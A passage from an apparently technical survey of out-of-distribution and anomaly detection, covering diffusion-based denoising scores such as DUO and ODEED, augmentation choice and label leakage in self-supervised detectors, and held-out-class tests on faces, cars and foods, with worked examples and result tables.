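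$$\underbrace{V_{\text{OOD}} - V_{\text{ID}}}_{\text{denoisability gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert D_{\text{OOD}}(y) - D_{\text{ID}}(y) \rVert^2}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

where the second average runs over noisy OOD inputs y. The mismatch is the penalty for using the wrong denoiser, and it can't be negative. The denoisability gap compares how hard the two kinds of data are to denoise at all, and it can have either sign. If the OOD data is easier by more than the mismatch, it gets the lower error, and the detector ranks the two sets the wrong way round.

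A one-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose ID and OOD data are both normally distributed with mean zero, with variance 1 for ID and 0.1 for OOD, and we add noise ε of variance 1 to get y = x + ε. Half the variance of a noisy ID value comes from the signal, so the ideal ID denoiser halves y. Its error on an input x is x/2 − ε/2, and the squared error averaged over the noise is x²/4 + 1/4. The mean squared error is therefore 0.5 for ID inputs and 0.275 for OOD inputs, which is 0.225 lower for OOD inputs.

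An ideal denoiser for the OOD data would multiply y by 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091, and its average error would also be 0.091. The denoisability gap is therefore 0.091 − 0.5 = −0.409. The two denoisers differ by 0.409y, and the noisy OOD values have variance 1.1, so the mismatch is 0.409² × 1.1 = 0.184. The sum is −0.225 again. The ID denoiser is wrong for the OOD inputs, but they are so close to the average that halving them adds little error. The likelihood paradox similarly favours data near the centre of the training distribution.

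Javid and colleagues checked this on trained networks by also training a denoiser on house numbers. With CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID, the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of the denoisability gap, depending on the noise level. Reconstruction error alone gave AUROCs of 14.8% and 12.2%.

This contradicts *EigenScore*, which Shoushtari also co-wrote and which argues that an ID denoiser's error is larger on OOD inputs on average. Its proof shows only that a denoiser made for other data can't have a lower error than the ideal denoiser for the inputs. In the example, the ID denoiser's error on OOD inputs is 0.275, and the ideal denoiser's is 0.091. But a detector has only the ID denoiser, so it has to compare 0.275 with that denoiser's error on ID inputs, which is 0.5. *Beyond Penalization* (2026), which flags unfamiliar actions and states when an agent learns from recorded data, also treats reconstruction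 error as a direct measure of how well an input fits the training data.

### Sensitivity as a second signal

Even when reconstruction error is misleading, the denoiser's sensitivity to small input changes may differ between ID and OOD inputs. Suppose that ID values are always −1 or 1, OOD values are always 0, and the noise has variance 1. The ideal ID denoiser maps a noisy value y to tanh(y). Its average error is 0.45 for ID and 0.39 for OOD, so the error wrongly ranks the OOD inputs as more familiar. But the average slope of tanh at the noisy values is 0.45 for ID and 0.61 for OOD. The OOD slope is higher because noisy OOD values are more often near zero, where either ID value could be the source and the curve is steepest.

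This is a simple version of a result by Javid and colleagues about ID data on two parallel sheets and OOD data midway between them. With heavy noise, an ID input could have come from either sheet, so the denoiser outputs a point near the middle, where the OOD data lie. OOD inputs therefore have lower denoising error than ID inputs. With little noise, they have higher error again. At every noise level in between, uncertainty about the clean image is on average higher for OOD inputs, and the slope of an ideal denoiser is proportional to this uncertainty. The difference in uncertainty disappears close to the maximum noise.

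Their detector, DUO, combines this sensitivity with the reconstruction error. It adds noise to the test image, pushes the noisy image a small distance in each of 32 random directions, and records how the features in one layer of the denoiser change. The sensitivity score is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of these changes, which measures how strongly the features respond in their three most active directions. DUO measures this inside the network because later layers can weaken the signal before it reaches the output. After rescaling both scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ID images, it computes

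$$S = \gamma\, z_{\text{error}} + (1-\gamma)\, z_{\text{sensitivity}}$$

The table shows AUROCs for the separate scores and the combination.

| ID → OOD | Error alone | Sensitivity alone | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 14.8% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-100 → house numbers | 12.2% | 89.9% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 86.1% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 63.3% | 65.7% |
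| CIFAR-100 → faces | 69.7% | 50.1% | 54.4% |
| Average of 12 pairs | 70.4% | 85.6% | 89.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from sensitivity. Adding the error helps on average, but it lowers performance by six points for CIFAR-100 against house numbers, where the error is lower on OOD inputs than on in-distribution ones. For faces, sensitivity is no better than guessing and makes the combination worse than the error alone. A user without OOD examples can't tell which case applies.

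### How DUO chooses its layer

Sensitivity varies a lot between layers, so DUO selects one without using OOD data. It rotates held-out ID images by 90, 180 or 270 degrees or flips them vertically, then chooses the layer whose sensitivity best separates these copies from the originals. It uses the same altered images to set the weight γ.

This resembles CSI's use of rotated images as stand-ins for anomalies, and it also assumes that the data has a usual orientation. The selected layer separated altered copies from originals with an AUROC of 97% for high-resolution faces and 87% for CIFAR-10, but only 69% for house numbers. Aerial photographs and tissue slides usually have no standard orientation, so the test might barely distinguish between layers, or it might favour one that responds to the kind of hidden cue that rotation predictors relied on in colon slides.

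Javid and colleagues had to change the test when they applied DUO to recorded movements of simulated robots, which cannot be rotated like pictures. They used added noise, shuffled time steps and reversed time instead. DUO recognised random movements almost perfectly, but its AUROC was only 51% to 58% when a model trained on mixed-quality recordings had to flag medium-quality ones.

They also tried choosing the layer and noise levels using real OOD examples, which raised the average over the 12 pairs from 89.7% to 92.0%. They take this as a sign that better selection could improve the detector. However, the examples were faces for three of the four models, and the net gain came entirely from pairs in which faces were the OOD set, so the examples mostly helped to detect other images of the same kind. For CIFAR-100 against faces, the AUROC rose from 54.4% to 76.9%, while for CIFAR-100 against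 house numbers it fell slightly.

### Other scores from the same models

Several other recent detectors use signals other than reconstruction error. EigenScore measures the uncertainty in the denoiser's estimate of the clean image, using the largest eigenvalues of its covariance matrix. It needs about 7,000 passes through the network and 9.5 seconds per image, compared with 197 passes and 0.3 seconds for DUO. *GEPC* (2026) tests whether flipping, rotating or shifting an image changes the denoiser's response in the corresponding way, which should hold for in-distribution images if the training data has those symmetries. DiffPath measures the shape of the path an image follows as the model turns it into noise.

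| Test | DUO | Best other diffusion score |
|---|---|---|
| Main benchmark, 12 pairs | 89.7% | 83.8% (EigenScore) |
| Near OOD, 4 pairs | 83.5% | 79.4% (EigenScore) |
| High-resolution human faces, 2 pairs | 99.9% | 82.6% (GEPC) |
| Small ImageNet pictures, 2 pairs | 88.2% | 73.2% (EigenScore) |

Javid and colleagues report these averages. The high-resolution test uses animal faces and microscope images as OOD inputs, so it measures detection of quite different pictures, not of new kinds of human face.

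DUO's lead on near OOD is uncertain. In their own paper, Shoushtari and colleagues report 84.9% for EigenScore on the same four pairs, higher than DUO's result, and 86.9% on the main benchmark. They tuned the number of noise levels and the averaging method on validation data, whereas Javid and colleagues ran the competing methods with default settings in the near-OOD test. The discrepancy is even larger for the inpainting method, which scores 82.1% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers in this benchmark but 99.2% in Liu and colleagues' paper.

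The near-OOD average also combines very different results. DiffPath reached over 99% when the OOD set was Tiny ImageNet, a collection of shrunken photographs, but was close to chance at telling CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 apart. DUO did better on the CIFAR pairs, with 87.6% and 65.7%, but still scored slightly below SSD's 2021 results.

### Floods in satellite images

In many applications, all the images belong to one domain and the detector has to find a change within it. In *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models*, Le Bellier and Audebert (2024) trained diffusion models on satellite images of Germany and Louisiana taken before floods. They tested whether the models could recognise as out-of-distribution images taken after the floods, images with visibly flooded roads or buildings, and images of the other region.

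The ODEED score avoids random noise by using the fixed path that a diffusion model defines from each image to a noisy version and back. In principle the image returns exactly, but a computer follows the path in a limited number of steps, and the accumulated errors should be larger for unfamiliar images. The table compares ODEED with an autoencoder and with removing random noise in one step. Each cell gives the AUROC for the model trained on Germany, then for the one trained on Louisiana.

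| Score | After the flood | Visibly flooded | Other region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, squared error | 28.4% / 26.3% | 57.9% / 68.5% | 84.9% / 28.3% |
| One step, squared error | 28.8% / 42.2% | 68.5% / 73.4% | 86.3% / 33.5% |
| One step, LPIPS | 74.5% / 90.9% | 60.5% / 76.8% | 79.6% / 82.1% |
| ODEED, squared error | 65.6% / 69.0% | 83.6% / 86.9% | 41.2% / 60.9% |
| ODEED, LPIPS | 87.9% / 94.5% | 75.3% / 64.1% | 54.3% / 68.3% |

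ODEED performs best on both kinds of flood detection, but with a different distance measure for each. Le Bellier and Audebert suggest that images from before and after the flood differ in their overall look, which LPIPS captures, while flooding itself affects small areas. If so, some of the 94.5% may reflect a change in light or season instead of water. The best amount of noise depended on the task, and they tuned it on validation data. Having to tune it removes part of the advantage of an adjustable bottleneck, because the user has to know what kind of change to expect.

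With squared error and one-step denoising, a model trained on images of Germany flagged images of Louisiana well, but a model trained on Louisiana mostly ranked the two regions in the wrong order. These results fit the idea that the German images are easier to denoise, though Le Bellier and Audebert did not measure this.

The models may have learned little that is specific to a region. A model trained on Germany detected post-flood images of Louisiana as well as the model trained on Louisiana did, with an AUROC of 94.6%. This transfer is useful for finding floods, although the scores shifted, so the user would need a new threshold. It also helps explain why ODEED distinguished the regions poorly.

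In a simpler test on cloudy images, squared denoising error had an AUROC of 85.1%, compared with 88.3% for average image brightness. But denoising error had the lower FPR95 (29% against 42%).

### Views of the fetal heart

Unconditional diffusion models, which receive only the noisy image and the noise level, perform especially poorly when the ID data is varied. Mishra, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied this with fetal ultrasound images in *Dual Conditioned Diffusion Models for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. The ID data consisted of five standard views of the heart, and the OOD images showed the head, abdomen or femur. Graham and colleagues' method had an AUROC of only 63.9%. Given one view of the heart, the model often produced a different one, so its reconstructions of ID images also differed from the originals.

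Mishra and colleagues therefore gave the network two extra pieces of information while it removed the noise. One was the heart-view class, which came from the true labels during training and from a classifier at test time. The classifier was right on 88% of ID images. The other was a 128-number summary of the input image, computed by an autoencoder's encoder. They scored each image by how similar the classifier's features were for the input and its reconstruction.

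| Extra information | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Class of heart view | 75.3% |
| Summary of the image | 77.4% |
| Both | 77.6% |

The example with ID values of −1 and 1 shows why this helps. Under heavy noise, an unconditional model can't recover the original value, so it makes large errors on ID inputs. For an input in the group at 1, conditioning on the group lets the model output 1, which removes the error. An OOD value of 0 belongs to neither group, but the classifier still assigns it to one, so the model reconstructs it as −1 or 1, with an error of 1.

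An unconditional model's error depends on both whether the input is unfamiliar and how many different familiar images could have produced the noisy copy. This ambiguity matters little for centred faces, which look similar, but a great deal for five views of a beating heart or the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Adding more noise increases the ambiguity, but adding less lets the network copy unfamiliar inputs, which keeps their error low.

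A common way to address this problem is to use class labels. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), diffusion-based reconstruction methods typically condition the model on class labels, often the label "healthy". Such a detector needs no OOD examples, but it still needs class labels, so it isn't unlabelled in the sense used here.

The ultrasound results suggest that reconstruction may not need labels, since the summary of the image helped more than the class did, and adding the class to the summary gained only 0.2 points. But every row of the table uses the labelled classifier's features for the score, so the results don't show that a detector could work without labels. Using a summary also means deciding how much of the input to pass on, as with an autoencoder's code. Mishra and colleagues warn that conditioning on a small or grey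 copy of the input, as image-editing models do, would let the network reproduce OOD images too.

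## Choosing augmentations that suit the data and the anomaly

Many self-supervised detectors learn from altered copies of normal data. A rotation predictor learns to recognise the rotation, CSI learns to separate rotated copies from upright ones, and some autoencoders learn to undo the alteration. The altered copies stand in for anomalies, which the detector never sees in training, so its designer has to guess what the anomalies will look like.

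The right augmentation depends on the task. CutPaste, a method for finding defects in manufactured goods, copies a small patch of a normal image, pastes it elsewhere in the same image and trains a network to tell the result from the original. A misplaced patch looks more like a scratch or a stain than a rotated image does. On photographs of industrial products, CutPaste had an average AUROC of 90.9%, against 73.1% for rotation. But rotation and other changes to the whole image work better when the anomalies are different objects, such as birds among aeroplanes.

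Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022), in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, cite this contrast and argue that the success of self-supervised anomaly detection depends largely on the choice of augmentation. (A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training.) They also argue that published results overstate progress because researchers often pick an augmentation that happens to suit their test. The survey *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) likewise finds that self-supervised methods clearly outperform other detectors on CIFAR-10 classes, but that their advantage is less clear on industrial defects.

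### The alignment hypothesis

Yoo and colleagues treat anomalies as the output of an unknown process, gen, that turns normal inputs into anomalous ones. An augmentation, aug, is aligned with gen to the extent that the two functions make similar changes. The hypothesis has two parts:

- A detector trained with aug beats the same detector trained with another augmentation, aug′, if aug is better aligned with gen than aug′ is.
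- A detector trained without augmentation beats the one trained with aug if aug is poorly aligned with gen.

They tested this with 13 augmentations and three detectors. The denoising autoencoder learns to undo the augmentation. The augmentation predictor extends rotation prediction to other augmentations. DeepSAD is a version of Deep SVDD that also pushes augmented images away from the centre of the normal ones.

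In 360 of the 420 tasks, one class was normal and another was anomalous. These tasks covered every ordered pair of classes within each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the house numbers dataset. In the other 60, Yoo and colleagues made the anomalies by turning normal images upside down, inverting their colours or covering part of them with a black patch. They could therefore train a detector on exactly the change it would have to detect.

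The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the AUROC of the denoising autoencoder, then that of the augmentation predictor.

| Augmentation in training | Black patch | Upside down | Inverted colours | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patch | 97.4% / 79.7% | 59.3% / 50.3% | 65.4% / 50.8% | 60.4% / 50.5% |
| Upside down | 77.1% / 63.9% | 86.5% / 95.9% | 77.2% / 83.6% | 69.1% / 78.0% |
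| Inverted colours | 74.6% / 64.5% | 66.3% / 71.7% | 97.0% / 99.4% | 69.0% / 75.3% |
| Rotation, flip and shift | 81.3% / 76.0% | 72.6% / 94.4% | 72.4% / 88.1% | 62.1% / 86.3% |

Both detectors did best on each artificial anomaly when trained on the same change. The augmentation predictor reached 95.9% on upside-down images after training on flips, but did no better than chance on them after training on black patches.

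The wrong augmentation can also be worse than none. When the anomalies had black patches, the three augmentations that alter a small area improved on an ordinary autoencoder, but nine of the other ten performed significantly worse than the ordinary one.

The size of the change matters as well as its type. The black patches in the anomalies averaged about 20% of the image's width. Training with patches up to 40% of the width improved the denoising autoencoder, while patches of 60% or more made it worse than the ordinary autoencoder.

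An augmentation can help when it resembles the anomaly, as in a test on images of house numbers. With 6 as the normal digit and 9 as the anomaly, an ordinary autoencoder had an AUROC of 54.9% because it reproduced both digits well. A denoising autoencoder trained on rotated 6s reached 90.3%. An upside-down 6 looks much like a 9, and the network had learned to turn it back into a 6, so it also turned real 9s into 6s, which gave them a large reconstruction error.

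### What the hypothesis leaves open

Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis may seem obvious, but reply that researchers had not taken it into account when choosing how to test their methods. A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the process that "turns" a cat into a dog. Rotation and flipping worked best on the 360 tasks with natural classes. Yoo and colleagues suggest this is because many classes in these data sets are sensitive to geometric changes, but they did not measure alignment on those tasks, so the hypothesis explains these results only after the fact.

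Even with artificial anomalies, alignment can be hard to judge by eye. DeepSAD trained on rotated, flipped and shifted images detected black patches with an AUROC of 93.8%, although these augmentations change the whole image. Poor alignment also isn't always harmful. When the anomalies were upside-down images, none of the 13 augmentations made the denoising autoencoder significantly worse than the ordinary autoencoder.

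An augmentation can also improve detection of some anomalies at the expense of others. With aeroplanes as the normal class, DeepSAD trained on rotated images had a higher average AUROC than Deep SVDD. It was better at detecting birds, frogs and deer but worse at detecting cars and trucks, which Deep SVDD had detected easily. Yoo and colleagues' explanation is that cars and trucks usually appear with ground around them, which already distinguishes them from aeroplanes, whereas using rotated aeroplanes trains the network to detect odd objects against the sky. A user who mainly needs to detect trucks would be better off without the augmentation, despite the higher average.

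### Why tuning leaks labels

Someone training an ordinary classifier can try many augmentations and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out labelled images, but normal data alone provides no comparable measure. A low training loss may just mean the surrogate task is easy, as rotation prediction was on the colon slides.

In the early 2000s, researchers generated artificial anomalies uniformly at random, which avoids having to choose a particular kind. But images have so many pixel values that covering the possibilities would take an impractical number of samples. Augmentations concentrate on a few kinds of change, so they need far fewer samples but miss other changes.

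A poorly chosen augmentation can make a detector perform much worse. Yoo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *DSV*, trained detectors with black patches of 17 sizes, from almost nothing to 64% of the image. On pictures of carpet, the AUROC ranged from 24.2% to 81.5% depending on the size. A researcher with labelled test images could try all 17 sizes and report the best result, but a factory without labelled defects would have to pick one and might get 24.2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

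This is a case of label leakage, which *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (Li, Wang and van Leeuwen, 2025) defines as using information about the target that should not be available when selecting or training a model. Although the network never receives a label, the person tuning it uses labels to compare the results and keep the best setting. Klüttermann, Gupta and Müller (2025) also warn in *Evaluating Anomaly Detection Algorithms* that biased selection of hyperparameters inflates results across anomaly detection.

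Leakage can be less direct. Yoo and colleagues point to methods that train on outside images as examples of anomalies and choose a different outside collection for each test. For CIFAR-10, researchers used 80 Million Tiny Images, from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, and for ImageNet they used a larger version of ImageNet. Each choice suits its test unusually well, but a user who doesn't know what the anomalies will be couldn't make it.

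### Matching the augmentation to unlabelled data

If unlabelled test data contains some anomalies, it may be possible to choose an augmentation that imitates them without knowing which inputs are anomalous. If the features of the augmented images resemble those of the anomalies, then combining them with the features of the normal training images should give a set that resembles the features of the test data, which is a mix of normal images and anomalies.

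DSV turns this into a score for comparing trained detectors. It uses d(X, Y), the average distance between a member of X and a member of Y, and computes two quantities:

$$L_{\text{dis}} = \frac{d(T \cup A,\ U)}{d(T, A)}, \qquad L_{\text{sep}} = \frac{\mathrm{std}(U \text{ along the direction from } T \text{ to } A)}{d(T, A)}$$

The first is low when the test images lie on or near the line between the normal and augmented images. The second measures how far the test images spread along that line. The combined loss is

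$$L_{\text{DSV}} = L_{\text{dis}} - \frac{\min(L_{\text{sep}},\ 1/2)}{L_{\text{dis}}}$$

and the user keeps the detector with the lowest value.

Suppose the features are single numbers, with normal images at 0 and augmented images at 10, and half the test images are anomalies. If the anomalies are also at 10, both quantities are 0.5 and the loss is −0.5. If the anomalies are at 2, the first quantity is still 0.5, but the second falls to 0.1 and the loss rises to 0.3. The second quantity is therefore needed to tell a good match from a poor one. (The paper prints a maximum instead of a minimum, but its explanation calls for a cap at 1/2, and with a maximum both cases would get −0.5.)

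On 21 sets of industrial images, DSV chose patch sizes for four augmentations that alter part of an image. For three of the four augmentations, its choices gave the highest average AUROC of all the selection methods. With CutPaste, they gave 88.4%, compared with an average of 78.8% over all the patch sizes.

DSV has to train a detector for every candidate setting before it can compare them. ST-SSAD, which Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2025) introduced in *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, adjusts the setting during training. It alternates between two steps. First it trains the detector to separate normal images from augmented ones, and then it changes the augmentation to reduce an alignment loss:

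$$L_{\text{val}} = \frac{1}{2|U|} \sum_{z \in U} \bigl( \lVert z - \mu_T \rVert + \lVert z - \mu_A \rVert \bigr)$$

Here |U| is the number of unlabelled images, and μ_T and μ_A are the average features of the normal and augmented training images. Before computing the loss, ST-SSAD centres all the features and rescales them to a fixed overall spread. Otherwise the network could reduce the loss just by shrinking every feature towards zero.

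For example, suppose there is one normal training image at 0, one augmented image, and two unlabelled images, a normal one at 0 and an anomaly at 4. If the augmented image is also at 4, the loss after rescaling is 1. If it is at 2 (too weak an alteration) or 8 (too strong), the loss is about 1.21. Training therefore pushes the alteration towards the strength that matches the anomaly.

ST-SSAD requires augmentations whose settings can change smoothly. For defects, it uses a dark patch with blurred edges and adjusts the patch's size, shape and angle. For whole-object changes, it adjusts an angle of rotation. Because the result depends on the starting point, ST-SSAD tries four starting values and keeps the detector whose anomaly scores vary most on the unlabelled data.

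### Results on 41 tasks

Yoo and colleagues tested ST-SSAD on 23 kinds of defect in cables, carpets, grids and tiles, and on 18 pairs of house-number digits with 2 or 6 as the normal digit. The table gives averages of their published AUROCs. The middle row uses the same augmentation with a new random setting in each pass through the training data.

| Detector | 23 kinds of defect | 18 digit pairs |
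|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 60.9% | 57.1% |
| Random settings | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| ST-SSAD | 72.2% | 80.6% |

ST-SSAD clearly improved on random settings for digits, beating them on 16 of the 18 pairs. For defects, it beat them on only 13 of 23, and the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

The individual results vary far more than the averages. On the same carpet, ST-SSAD reached 93.8% for discoloured areas but 7.6% for metal contamination. For oil on tiles, it scored 55.4%, compared with 83.7% for random settings. Oil stains are brighter than the tile, and the augmentation can only darken, so no choice of size or shape will imitate them. Long, thin threads are also hard to imitate with a smooth patch. ST-SSAD finds good settings for an augmentation, but a person still has to choose the type, such as patches for defects or rotation for digits.

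Both methods also need unlabelled data that contains anomalies, whereas a detector in the basic setting has only normal data. This requirement is reasonable for a factory that has stored a month of uninspected photographs, or for anyone searching a fixed collection. But the stored data doesn't help with the first example of a new defect. Tuning on a collection that contains only scratches could even make the detector worse at finding other defects, for the same reason that training on rotated aeroplanes made it worse at finding trucks.

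### Graphs

People can look at an altered photograph and judge whether it resembles a defect. This is much harder with a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, such as research papers linked by citations or people linked by friendships. Graph detectors look for anomalous nodes, such as fraudulent accounts. The usual augmentations delete edges, hide some of a node's attributes or sample a small neighbourhood around it, and each has settings such as the share of edges to delete. Deforce, Lee and colleagues note in *TSA on AutoPilot* that time-series detectors of spikes, breaks and shifts in trend are also sensitive to the choice of augmentation.

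Li and colleagues tested ten self-supervised methods on up to ten graphs, varying only the self-supervision settings. The gap between the best and worst AUROC, as a share of the best, averaged 7% for the most stable method and 30% for the least stable. They also found that the methods' designers had often used labels to choose these settings. For example, ANEMONE combines two contrastive losses, and its designers used labels to set the weight between them to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8 for three citation networks.

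Their alternative, AutoGAD, selects settings from the anomaly scores alone. It takes the k nodes with the highest scores as the predicted anomalies and computes

$$T = \frac{\mu_{\text{top}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{top}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}}$$

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the scores in each group. Suppose one setting gives the top group a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, and the rest a mean of 4 and a variance of 3. Then T is 6/2 = 3. If another setting gives means of 10 and 7 and variances of 4 and 5, T is 1, so AutoGAD prefers the first.

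The settings it chose were better than the median setting for eight of the ten methods, by 0.6% to 5.6% on average. They fell short of the best setting by 2% to 14%. Some choices failed badly, and on one Facebook graph the chosen setting was 46% below the median.

Such failures are possible because T measures only how cleanly the scores divide into two groups. Li and colleagues prove that maximising T reduces both false alarms and missed anomalies, but the proof uses the true anomalies, while AutoGAD has to use the predicted ones. A detector that gives clearly higher scores to the wrong nodes can also get a high T. AutoGAD also needs a rough estimate of the number of anomalies to set k, and like DSV it works on data that contains them.

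### Tables

Tabular data, such as a spreadsheet with one record per row, offers even less guidance, because it has no upright position and the order of its columns usually means nothing. Researchers have nevertheless adapted the same surrogate tasks to it, and Mai, Davies and Griffin (2023), in *Understanding the limitations of self-supervised learning for tabular anomaly detection*, tested nine of them on 26 data sets. Some required the network to identify which rotation or shuffling of the columns had been applied, or which values came from another record. Others were contrastive, and one used a denoising autoencoder.

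None of the nine beat nearest-neighbour distance on the raw columns, even though Mai and colleagues reported the best-performing network and loss for each task, which favoured the self-supervised features. Reiss and colleagues had earlier reached the same conclusion about two methods designed for tables.

One data set contains over 500,000 network connections, each described by three numbers, and 0.4% of the connections are attacks. On the raw numbers, every simple detector had an AUROC of at least 87.9%, and the median was 99.7%. On features from a network trained to predict rotations, nearest-neighbour distance fell to 71.8%. But an isolation forest, which makes random cuts along single features and counts how many it takes to separate a record from the others, stayed at about 99%, as did a simple classifier trained with labels. The features therefore still contained the information needed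 to detect attacks, but the distances between records no longer reflected it well.

Mai and colleagues concluded that the networks add irrelevant directions. Suppose normal records differ by 0.1 in the one useful column and an anomaly differs from them by 1. If a network adds 100 directions in which every record varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.5, the typical distance between two normal records becomes 7.07 and the distance to the anomaly becomes 7.14, so a nearest-neighbour score can barely detect the anomaly.

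Results from removing feature directions support this account. When Mai and colleagues discarded the 10% of directions in which the training features varied most, every detector they tried improved, and discarding more made little further difference. The directions in which SSD's features varied most were also the least useful for detection.

The columns of a table are often already a concise description, chosen by someone who thought they mattered, so a network that condenses its input into features has much less to gain there than on the pixels of an image. However, Mai and colleagues used fairly small data sets, and they caution that self-supervision might do better with more data. They also used the networks only to produce features, whereas some of the original methods use the surrogate task's loss as the anomaly score.

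Self-supervision did help with some artificial anomalies. Contrastive features beat the raw columns when anomalies deviated slightly from a local cluster. When anomalies broke the usual relationships between columns, predicting rotations or replaced values worked better than the raw columns, and contrastive training did worst. This fits the alignment hypothesis, because replacing a few values with those of another record also breaks these relationships. A network must learn the relationships to recognise the replaced values. Contrastive training instead teaches it to match the altered record to the original, so it learns to ignore the broken relationships.

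## Held-out facial expressions, cars and foods

Many tests of detectors trained without labels take their OOD images from a second data set, so a detector can do well by picking up a difference in framing, background or image quality instead of a new class. Yang, Yu and Desell designed the adjacent test to remove these differences, and most of the detectors they tried did little better than guessing.

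### The adjacent test

The test holds out a random quarter of the classes in a labelled data set as OOD and trains the model only on images of the other three quarters. The model is then tested on unseen images of both groups, all from the same source. Yang, Yu and Desell ran the test three times with different random splits and averaged the results. They needed the labels to make the splits but did not use them to train the label-free detectors.

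They used three data sets whose classes look alike:

- Facial expressions: about 36,000 photographs of faces, sorted into seven expressions. A quarter of seven classes means only one or two held-out expressions per split.
- Stanford Cars: 16,185 photographs in 196 classes, most of them a particular make, model and year, such as the 2012 BMW M3 coupé.
- Food-101: 101,000 photographs of 101 dishes. Some of the training images have the wrong label.

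They also prove that a finite random sample can always miss a class. For instance, if a class makes up 0.1% of all images, a random training set of 1,000 images has a 37% chance of containing no images from it. An image of the missing class may then look very much like the training data.

Researchers used random splits of this kind before Yang, Yu and Desell, who describe the test as new to OOD detection. *LoD* (2025) holds out four of CIFAR-10's ten classes and 180 of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes, over five random splits, and credits the procedure to papers from 2018 and 2022. Ahmed and Courville also held out dog breeds and car types in 2019. Yang, Yu and Desell's newer contribution is to run such a test on several kinds of detector that work without labels, using data where all the classes look similar.

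### Results

The supervised baseline was a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, trained for about 150 passes through the data and scored by maximum softmax probability. Yang, Yu and Desell trained the same kind of network without labels for about 500 passes, once with SimCLR and once with rotation prediction. They scored both networks' features by Mahalanobis distance, as SSD does, and by nearest-neighbour distance. All the networks used images of 64 by 64 pixels.

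They also tested Liu and colleagues' diffusion inpainting detector and CLIPN, which uses a network pretrained on captioned pictures. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Detector | Faces | Cars | Foods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, maximum softmax probability | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance | 55.0% | 52.7% | 64.4% |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 52.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
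| Rotation, Mahalanobis distance | 46.6% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Rotation, nearest neighbours | 46.1% | 51.1% | 49.7% |
| Diffusion, LPIPS | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| Diffusion, squared error | 55.3% | 51.6% | 52.5% |
| CLIPN, "agree to differ" score | 44.2% | 81.1% | 84.9% |
| CLIPN, maximum softmax probability | 58.7% | 76.5% | 80.5% |

Detectors trained without labels or captions scored between 46% and 55%, except for SimCLR on foods. Dishes probably differ more in shape and texture than car models do, which would make held-out foods easier for SimCLR to detect.

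FPR95 was poor for all of them, at 89% to 96%, compared with 95% for random guessing. The supervised baseline was only somewhat better, at 88% on faces, 89% on cars and 81% on foods.

The gap on cars is well established, because the AUROCs of the supervised baseline and the SimCLR detectors varied by less than one point between splits, and those of the rotation and diffusion detectors by less than two. On faces, the SimCLR detectors' AUROCs varied by four or five points, but the baseline was still about 16 points ahead.

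### Heat maps of the face features

SimCLR may be able to match two altered copies of a face by head shape, hair and lighting, without using the mouth or eyebrows.

Yang, Yu and Desell looked for evidence of this with Grad-CAM, a method that estimates which regions of an image most affect a network's output. It takes the grids of numbers computed by a late layer, weights each by how strongly the output depends on it, and adds them up to produce a coarse heat map that can be laid over the photograph. In their examples, the SimCLR network responded only weakly to the mouth and eyebrows, where people look to recognise an expression.

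They call this condition label blindness and prove that detection must fail if the surrogate task and the labels depend on independent features. The heat maps are weaker evidence than the proof might suggest, because they show a few example faces and a region with a weak response may still contribute some information.

A more direct test would fit a simple classifier to the SimCLR features and measure how often it recognises the expression. Yang, Yu and Desell used a nearest-neighbour classifier to choose the best version of each SimCLR and rotation network, but they don't report its accuracy. This selection also required class labels, which probably helped the unlabelled detectors slightly.

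### The same detector on other tests

SimCLR with nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of at least 98.1% on all three ID data sets when the OOD images came from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 instead. A detector that misses unfamiliar car models can therefore still flag images of unrelated objects, such as frogs.

Other detectors also do well on these ID sets when the OOD images are very different. *FA* (2025) tests methods that adapt a network trained on captioned images, using 16 labelled pictures per class. With plants, places and textures as OOD, one existing method had an average AUROC of 99.5% on Food-101 and nearly 100% on Stanford Cars. These results don't show how well it would detect OOD images that look more like the ID foods or cars.

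Networks trained without labels can sometimes detect held-out classes too. The next table gives AUROCs for the adjacent test on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the better of the two distance scores for each network trained without labels.

| Detector | Held-out CIFAR-10 classes | Held-out CIFAR-100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 85.3% | 78.3% |
| SimCLR | 77.6% | 70.2% |
| Rotation | 71.4% | 48.1% |

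Yang, Yu and Desell suggest that SimCLR learns more relevant features on these sets and that the classes look less alike. An aeroplane and a dog differ in outline, background and colour, so features that distinguish photographs in general also help distinguish the classes.

The difference between SimCLR and the supervised network on CIFAR-10 is uncertain, because their AUROCs varied between splits by eight and six points respectively. SimCLR with Mahalanobis distance did slightly better than the supervised network on FPR95 (69% against 73%). Unlabelled detectors fail on held-out classes when the features that distinguish the classes help little with the surrogate task, or when the score uses those features poorly. These results don't support the claim that they fail on held-out classes in general.

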